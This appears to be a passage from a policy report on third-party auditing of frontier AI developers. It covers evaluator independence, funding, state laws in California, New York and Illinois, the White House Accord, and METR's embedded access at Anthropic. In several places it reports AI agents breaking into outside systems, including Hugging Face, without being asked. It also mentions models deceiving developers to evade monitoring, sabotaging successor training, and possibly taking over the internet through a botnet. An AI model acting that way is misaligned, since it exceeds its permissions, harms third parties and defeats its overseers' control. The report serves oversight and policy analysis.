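The conclusion can now cover the company, not just one model. The auditor might state that none of the company's models above an agreed size exceeded the limit in the study, and that monitoring would reveal changes that could invalidate this finding. But the study could be too small. With 40 people in each group and about a fifth of each succeeding, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points either way, far more than the five-point limit. Three years of access would remove most doubts about the developer's honesty, but a bigger study would be needed to settle how much the model helps.

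### Evaluators that need the companies they check

Many evaluators are small, and the Frontier Model Forum says few can do rigorous and secure work on frontier models. Their funding also varies. METR relies on donations from funders including The Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, and also lists the UK AI Security Institute as a supporter. AI companies give it access to models and free tokens. OpenAI counts subsidised use of its models as compensation, so even an evaluator that refuses fees can receive something of value from the companies it tests.

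Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list other ties that could make an evaluator lenient. It may depend on repeat contracts with one company. Its staff may have come from a developer and still own shares they cannot sell yet, or may hope to work for one later. They cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives systematically biased findings in management's favour. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

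METR also combines roles, since it offers to help developers write their safety frameworks and then assesses developers' work. Unlike Andersen, METR relies on donors, but an evaluator may still find it awkward to criticise a policy it helped write.

Private evaluators and the AI institutes share a problem of access that donations cannot solve. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who has written laws on AI auditors, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." This is second-hand testimony from a politician who supports stronger rules. However, METR and Apollo have published unflattering findings about OpenAI's models, so developers do not suppress everything unwelcome.

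In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they urged the leading companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also suggested that each company give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff.

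These demands conflict with the developers' texts on two points. Evaluators cannot have full editorial control if OpenAI has the right to approve their publications, and giving them the same access as a safety employee goes far beyond the minimum that the Forum recommends. Admitting several groups would make it harder for a company to hide a bad result by dropping one evaluator. Readers could also compare the groups' reports, which would help expose a lenient evaluator.

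Developers have a serious reason to limit access, because every additional person who can see a model's weights or training methods could leak them. An auditor who works for two rivals could also carry secrets between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes measures from other industries, such as having auditors work on company premises, on monitored computers and under contracts with penalties for leaks. Software can also let an auditor run tests without seeing the model. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

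### Paying from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They say large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

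At the prices in *Frontier AI Auditing*, $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits at AAL-1, or perhaps ten at AAL-2. The shortage of qualified people might then matter more than money. However, under the formula, a developer that rents its computing power could pay very little while building models as capable as its rivals', because it has little capital spending of its own.

Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute as well, to avoid repeating the mistakes of bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. OpenAI defends direct payment, arguing that evaluators need stable funding and that no payment depends on the result. That condition rules out paying for a favorable result, but an evaluator may still go easy on a client in the hope of getting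 another contract.

A fund would remove that temptation but leave other problems. Developers could still refuse an assessor the fund had picked unless they also gave up the right to choose who gets access. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum convene the first contributors and supply the first money, which would give the industry strong influence over the fund's early rules. An evaluator that got most of its income from the fund would also have a reason to please whoever ran it.

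### Borrowing from accountants

Brown thinks much of this rule-writing is unnecessary. Accountants already have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for checking claims other than past financial results. It requires the practitioner to be competent, sceptical and independent of the organisation under examination, and it defines two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives an opinion that the claim holds. With limited assurance, the practitioner says only that nothing came to light to suggest a serious error, wording close to that of an AAL-1 conclusion.

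The European Union has tried this approach in its Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the big accounting firms could check whether a platform had a risk process and followed its own policies, but they struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because hardly any technical criteria existed and each firm had to make up its own. He concludes that the profession's rules are ready for AI but the criteria are missing.

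Brown's firm helped lobby for that method and also trains auditors, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But his evidence fits the worked example above, where the hard part was deciding what counts as serious help. His argument is weaker against AAL-3 and AAL-4, because neither of ISAE 3000's two levels of assurance was designed for a company that may be hiding a training run from its auditor.

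Even the basic terms are unsettled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check on results, usually after release, and "assurance" for a broader and more constructive review of how an organisation works. Much of what Brundage and colleagues call auditing would be assurance under these definitions. Kim and colleagues also tested their method on a tool for tagging business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. They ran the trials themselves, and neither system was a frontier model, but few competing proposals include any trial.

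### Who follows the rules

Uptake is uneven. The Forum's report describes its members' existing practice, so they had little to change. OpenAI follows its own playbook, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents the playbook as groundwork for common standards. Evaluators that want to test OpenAI's models have a reason to follow its advice even where they would have chosen another method.

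Auditors of ordinary AI products have even less in common. Fathom interviewed people who do this work for *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* and found no shared definition of independence or conflict of interest. Brown told Fathom that clients cannot tell which firms are competent. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN said that accreditors need to supervise these firms, as they already supervise certifiers under ISO/IEC 42006. No established body supervises evaluators of frontier models in this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American board that supervises auditors of public companies.

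Governments have started to decide who counts as an independent evaluator. California is setting up a register, and in June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should have to be under the EU's Code of Practice. Until the Commission settles those requirements, companies that signed the Code have considerable freedom to decide whether an evaluator is independent enough.

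## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have made frontier safety frameworks, previously voluntary company commitments, a legal requirement. California went first with SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois adopted most of its wording within ten months. Lawmakers in all three states also considered making developers hire independent auditors, but only Illinois enacted the requirement. In 2026 California began to regulate the auditors themselves.

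### The bill that failed and the one that passed

SB 53 grew out of a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire an outside auditor, and to keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and that rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems are developing.

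Newsom then asked a working group of academics and policy experts for advice. Its June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. An early version of the bill included independent audits from 2030. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers removed the audits that September to meet opponents' objections. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. They removed whistleblower protection for contractors but kept it for employees, so an outside tester who reports a danger has less legal protection than a member of staff.

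### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 basic calculations, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models internally.

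These large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. They can change their framework at any time, but must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks but sets no thresholds or safeguards itself. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. xAI only broke a promise when it released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, but it is now illegal for a large developer to release a frontier model without the required summaries.

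This design gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a company cannot breach a commitment it never made. It also lets companies weaken commitments they have already made. Anthropic could remove its implied promise to pause in February 2026 without violating the rule on changes, because it published and explained the new policy.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with exactly $500 million in revenue would risk a $1 million fine for one violation, or 0.2 percent of its revenue. The European Union's ceiling of 3 percent would allow a fine of $15 million.

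### New York acts first and copies anyway

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and early drafts included third-party audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

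The amended version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text drops the audit requirement and sets much lower fines. The whistleblower protections were also removed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

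Lawmakers in California and New York put on record that they were making a voluntary company practice compulsory. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the law, the legislature finds that major developers have "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all of them report enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the same finding, with "information" in place of "reporting".

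Both laws also define catastrophic risk the same way. The definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if a model helped make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Both exclude information that is already public in a similar form.

### What Illinois took from each state

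The Illinois General Assembly had several bills to choose from. *HB4799* used the title of California's law and its plan for a public computing cluster, renaming "CalCompute" to "ILCompute". *HB4705* combined outside audits with rules on chatbots and child protection. The bill that became law, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (MeriTalk, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

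| Provision | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing duties 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Models and companies covered | More than 10^26 calculations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Framework | How the company "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | California's wording |
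| Reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing with the state before operating | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois drafters used the earlier California law's wording for the framework and the earlier New York law's wording for the reporting deadline, which is counted from when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. All three states require a report within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

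A shared drafting error is even stronger evidence of copying, because two teams working separately would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place. New York's disclosure statement must name anyone who owns 5 percent or more of a privately held developer. Partway through this provision, the drafters switch from "large frontier developer" to "such owner", a term the statute does not define. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) switches to "the owner" at the same point.

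In California and Illinois, the reports go to the state's emergency management agency, while in New York they will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write further rules and will charge developers for its costs. The department is used to supervising banks and insurers, so it may question developers more closely than agencies that mainly prepare for disasters.

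### A gap that spread with the text

The three laws share a definition of "critical safety incident". Losing control of a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, which caused no reported deaths or injuries. It would have had to report the break-in only if the agents' conduct met the conditions on deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

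In September 2025, California's lawmakers made a concession to opponents of the state's bill by narrowing several categories of incident to cover only events that cause actual harm. New York and Illinois then copied the narrower version, so it will affect what developers have to report in all three states.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, risk summaries and honest public statements.

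The previous section compared developers' and researchers' answers on access, payment and publication. Illinois has now settled much of this by statute:

- The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. That is more than the "minimum information necessary" that the Frontier Model Forum recommends. The developer can insist on reviews at its own offices and restrict note-taking.
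- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the findings.
- The auditor has to describe any material failures to comply, assess the company's internal controls, and disclose conflicts of interest.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer still chooses the auditor and redacts the report. Even the attorney general may get only a redacted copy on request. The developer must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

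The audit also shares the main weakness of SB 53. Because the company writes the framework, an auditor can find full compliance with a policy that requires very little. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but hardly any exist for frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the delay to 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

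The cost of audits could also be a problem. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a close audit of a company's release decisions would cost at least $1 million. If a missed audit counts as one violation, the penalty for a first offence could be less than that, though penalties for repeat offences would soon exceed the cost of the audit.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about people who audit AI, neither of which requires companies to have an audit. Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, anyone in California who audits AI controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law must register. Illinois will begin requiring audits a year earlier, but it will not register the auditors.

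According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, the independence rules in AB 1405 bar auditors from taking on work if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors also cannot evaluate their own earlier work, and anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company within the past 12 months cannot be assigned to it. Under these rules, an organisation that helped write a developer's framework would probably have to decline to audit it. The audit provisions in Illinois only require the auditor to disclose such a conflict, unless it is also financial.

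Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limits, the evidence, and the remedies for any deficiencies. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove them from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, adds a voluntary credential for auditors that prove their expertise in assessing AI risks. An auditor with the credential, called an Independent Verification Organization, must report each year on its methods and any funding that could affect its independence. To avoid duplicate work, the state must let companies reuse audits done under similar requirements, such as ISO/IEC 42001, after checking what those audits left out.

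A clause in SB 813 about lawsuits gives companies a reason to pay for these audits. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the company's audit under SB 813 "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. Lawyers don't yet know how courts will apply this. If a model gave a hospital dangerous advice and the hospital sued, the developer could point to an audit that found its precautions sound, and the court could count this in the developer's favour. But if the same report listed a deficiency that the developer never fixed, the hospital could use it as evidence of negligence. The clause could therefore encourage companies to fix the problems auditors find, or to choose auditors who are likely to find few.

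### The executive order and its four questions

Nine days later Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verification organisations. Mondaq's analysis gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date the register opens.

The order also called for recommendations from national experts by 16 November 2026 on whether four measures were feasible and would work:

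1. Placing staff from verification organisations inside frontier developers.
2. Having these organisations verify developers' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.
3. A "kill switch" for frontier models, which the government would verify.
4. Wider incident reporting that covers loss of control.

Each measure would strengthen SB 53, and two would bring back ideas from SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, which included outside auditors and the ability to shut a model down. The fourth would address the gap that the states copied from one another. Even if the experts' advice had led California to change its definition, New York and Illinois would still have needed to amend their own laws, because each state copied the text instead of referring to it.

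### Why a company might want its own policy made law

Anthropic backed SB 53, writing to the Assembly committee that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It named its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar policies at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. It warned that without a law, developers could face growing pressure to weaken their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

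A company that already tests its models and publishes the results has paid for the staff and procedures. A law requiring this work adds little to its costs but makes rivals spend money too, so they gain less by skipping it. SB 53 also offered an alternative to stricter regulation. Anthropic praised it for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that, in its view, had plagued SB 1047.

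Five months after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic backed away from a commitment. The law required the company to publish the change but did not prevent it. Coercion, in the sense used earlier, now supports publishing a framework, while competition still shapes what companies put in it.

Most of the organised industry response was hostile. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless lawmakers made changes. In a joint letter, they argued that:

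- the rules should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's revenue, because small firms can build dangerous models too, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown;
- a developer should not have to answer for a model that others have substantially modified;
- reports on internal use every three months were unnecessary, and hackers or foreign governments might steal them;
- a $1 million fine was too much for a paperwork error, and companies should have 60 days to correct mistakes.

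The first point is a good one, and Newsom's working group had also made it. But acting on it would have brought more companies under the law, whereas the amendments had just raised the revenue threshold. The trade groups got less detailed frameworks and a lower fine, but the final law has no 60-day period for corrections. New York later restored the requirement to describe the framework "in detail".

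Supporters and critics of compulsory audits disagree about how a legal duty affects the quality of the work. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who promoted both auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies might test their models merely to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements could prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, answered that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it, and that assessors then find it harder to win support inside the company for deeper changes. His argument applies especially to Illinois, where the minimum is whatever the developer wrote in its framework. But without the law, developers there that did not volunteer would not be audited at all.

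### Federal attempts to override the states

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one standard or several. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national compliance standard, because developers will offer the same models throughout the country. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's view is more convincing for the duties that the states share. A company can publish one framework detailed enough for New York, report every incident within 72 hours, and hire one auditor a year. People outside Illinois will also be able to read its published audit. The patchwork could grow if New York's regulator uses its power to write rules, or if other states add conflicting requirements.

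On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which aimed to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. The order did not deter the three states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, as the law firm Alston & Bird pointed out, Illinois followed in July, and California passed its auditor laws in September. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, but the administration can ask a court to strike one down, or Congress can override it with a federal statute, known as pre-emption.

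The states prepared for a federal law. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three statutes let developers meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following a federal equivalent that the state has approved. Illinois, however, will approve a federal rule only if it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own. If Congress passed a weaker law without expressly overriding the states, developers would still need a yearly audit in Illinois.

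California feared a federal ban on state AI laws, but its own SB 53 cancels any city or county rule adopted on or after 1 January 2025 that governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. In Shipan and Volden's study, state bans on local smoking rules made cities much less likely to act. A federal ban could similarly discourage states that have not yet passed AI laws.

The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Members of both parties in California's delegation support it, including Republican Jay Obernolte. Ted Lieu, a Democrat and co-chair of the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on it in September 2026. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Lieu said he could imagine California's work influencing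 Congress too.

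## The White House Accord and the pledge to hire outside auditors

Illinois will not require outside audits of frontier developers until 2028, and California and New York do not require them. In the autumn of 2026, six American technology companies promised to act much sooner. Anthropic pledged on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. On 29 September both joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise of independent audits. On 3 December the six agreed to hire an auditor by the end of that month.

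### Amodei's essay

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The damage was small, but nobody had asked the models to attack those systems.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, so progress could outrun people's ability to control it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also sacrificed themselves for their group's success, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wanted every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it.

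His plan has three steps:

1. Developers give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other developers. The evaluators would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, since a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing so.

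Outside evaluators had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the summer's incidents, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only staff use it, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Much also depends on company procedures that a tester with only the model cannot inspect, such as whether monitoring covers every running copy. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the break-in at Hugging Face did happen during one of OpenAI's own tests, and an outsider waiting for the finished model would not have seen it.

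### OpenAI's promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that he liked the idea of giving outside evaluators employee-like access and that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He added that the need to pace development had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks.

Other leaders offered support but made no commitment. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" but outlined no policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* also counts Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters. President Trump refused to back a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

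### Six signatures at the White House

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump and the six companies signed a one-page text. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI sent their chief executives, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised.

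| Layer | What each company promised | What the Accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, and to ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How good the controls have to be |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How separate this team is from the people it checks |
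| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have an independent party assess whether the controls operate as intended | Who qualifies, what they may see and what they may publish |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | What the directors must do about a serious finding, and how soon |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This matches part of Amodei's second step, and the outside auditor is a weaker version of his first. But the Accord doesn't limit the speed of development or require employee-like access. A company could fulfil the third layer with a review lasting a few weeks, about as long as the shortest audits *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes.

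The essay may have influenced the Accord less than the dates suggest. Mondaq describes the Accord's design as management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight, an arrangement many companies already have for other risks. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* noted that the companies already took some of these measures or had promised to.

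Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that people should trust self-policing so much after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers could reduce the risks.

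### Criteria, auditors, publication and bad findings

The Accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and no agency supervises it. Auditors mainly check whether a company's controls work "as intended", so they judge the company against its own goals. A developer that aims to catch only 80 percent of its agents' unauthorised connections will pass if it catches 80 percent. Audits under ISO/IEC 42001 and Illinois's law have the same problem.

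Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the government will not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors and calls the omission a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may audit. But the question is fair, because a signatory could hire METR, a large accounting firm or a start-up with no track record and still keep its promise.

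The companies do not have to publish anything, so the public may have to take their word for what an auditor found. The Accord's least developed part is its response to bad findings. The board committee has to make sure that the company fixes any problems, but the Accord sets no deadline and does not require a company to stop training, delay a release or tell the government.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

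Anthropic began carrying out its pledge about a month after making it. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that METR staff had started receiving employee-like access. It also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with several more, including Hugging Face.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in a few categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may publicly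 object to redactions it considers excessive, without revealing what was redacted, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic protects details of the architecture because METR may also work for its rivals, but it generally intends to share them when the stakes justify it. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic on separate projects cannot see the team's work. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators had called for full editorial control and the same access as a company's own safety staff, and these terms come close to that.

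METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays TechCrunch's description of three tiers:

- At the top, METR has access close to that of employees.
- In the middle, evaluators get less information but may still publish without approval.
- At the bottom, evaluators such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

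All three would probably count as independent evaluation under the Accord, so readers learn little from a company's statement that it "works with independent evaluators" unless the company also discloses the terms.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners answer to an authority that the bank must obey, while METR works at Anthropic's invitation and no law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement. California could change that if it places verifiers inside developers, a possibility Newsom raised in his September order.

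### The December deadlines

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies, including SpaceX, which now owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement issued afterwards. The companies are to set up an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. They also "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. The wording is softer for the fourth layer, where each company "will aim" to have its independent board committee meet by the same January date to review compliance.

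*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes another passage of the statement. By the end of December, the companies will announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls that monitor their models, including controls to stop the models from entering outside systems unexpectedly.

The auditor is therefore due a month before the minimum standards, and for some of the technical controls only a plan is due by then. An auditor who starts on 1 January may have little to check against. Starting early could let the auditor point out weaknesses before the company settles its standards, but the auditor would later have to judge standards based partly on its own advice. It is also unclear from the statement whether the six will share one set of standards or each write their own.

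The auditor's job has also changed. In September the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls worked, which requires examining its procedures and logs. In December the job became monitoring "model safety", which a company could take to mean testing the model. A company could have its auditor do either and claim to have met the deadline, but the public would learn quite different things from each.

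### How far each company has got

On the four-step scale, a company makes a public statement by naming an auditor, puts the terms in writing by signing a contract, and puts them into practice by giving the auditor access. The fourth step, the outside check, is the auditor's report.

| Company | Auditor named | Contract | Access | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | Main terms with METR made public | Six METR staff, since October | METR may publish without approval |
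| OpenAI | No duty to name one | Due by 31 December | Employee-like access promised in September | No duty to publish |
| Google | No duty to name one | Due by 31 December | Unspecified | No duty to publish |
| Meta | No duty to name one | Due by 31 December | Unspecified | No duty to publish |
| Nvidia | No duty to name one | Due by 31 December | Unspecified | No duty to publish |
| xAI | No duty to name one | Due by 31 December | Unspecified | No duty to publish |

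Anthropic has reached the third step. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the previous year, but the real test of the new arrangement will be a report in which METR criticises something Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

OpenAI has long worked with outside testers, including METR and Apollo, but its sample contracts required them to get its written approval before publishing. To match Anthropic's terms, it would have to drop that clause for its embedded evaluators. As of mid-October, OpenAI had not yet carried out its version of the pledge.

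That month OpenAI also dismissed employees who said it had punished them over contact with evaluators, which OpenAI denied. The dismissals alone do not show the reason for them. The dates of the contacts, the company's rules on speaking to evaluators, and its treatment of other staff who broke the same rules would be better evidence. The dispute matters for the pledge because embedded evaluators learn much of what they know from the company's staff. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a co-worker on alignment risks. If employees elsewhere believe they could be fired for such conversations, even an embedded evaluator may learn little.

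Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted independent evaluation of their models under the EU's Code of Practice. Meta and Nvidia had not signed the Code, so the Accord adds more to their commitments. The pledge to have an outside auditor examine the company's controls is new for all six, because the Code mentions this only "as appropriate".

### Explaining the speed

The summer's incidents clearly influenced the content of the promises. The Accord's first layer covers models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", and the December roadmap also covers this danger. But Anthropic already wanted outside checks before the July break-in. In June, Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He cited as evidence Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities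 had alarmed the security world. The incidents probably made outside checks more urgent and shifted attention from finished models to the development process. They do not explain why OpenAI, where the worst incident occurred, promised embedded evaluators only after its main rival had done so.

Rivalry explains that better. Soon after Amodei proposed a specific form of access, OpenAI matched it. The two companies compete for the same researchers, and Amodei has described how that competition can spread a practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he recalls asking recruits who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and he does not claim that this happened with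 evaluators. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, leading rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

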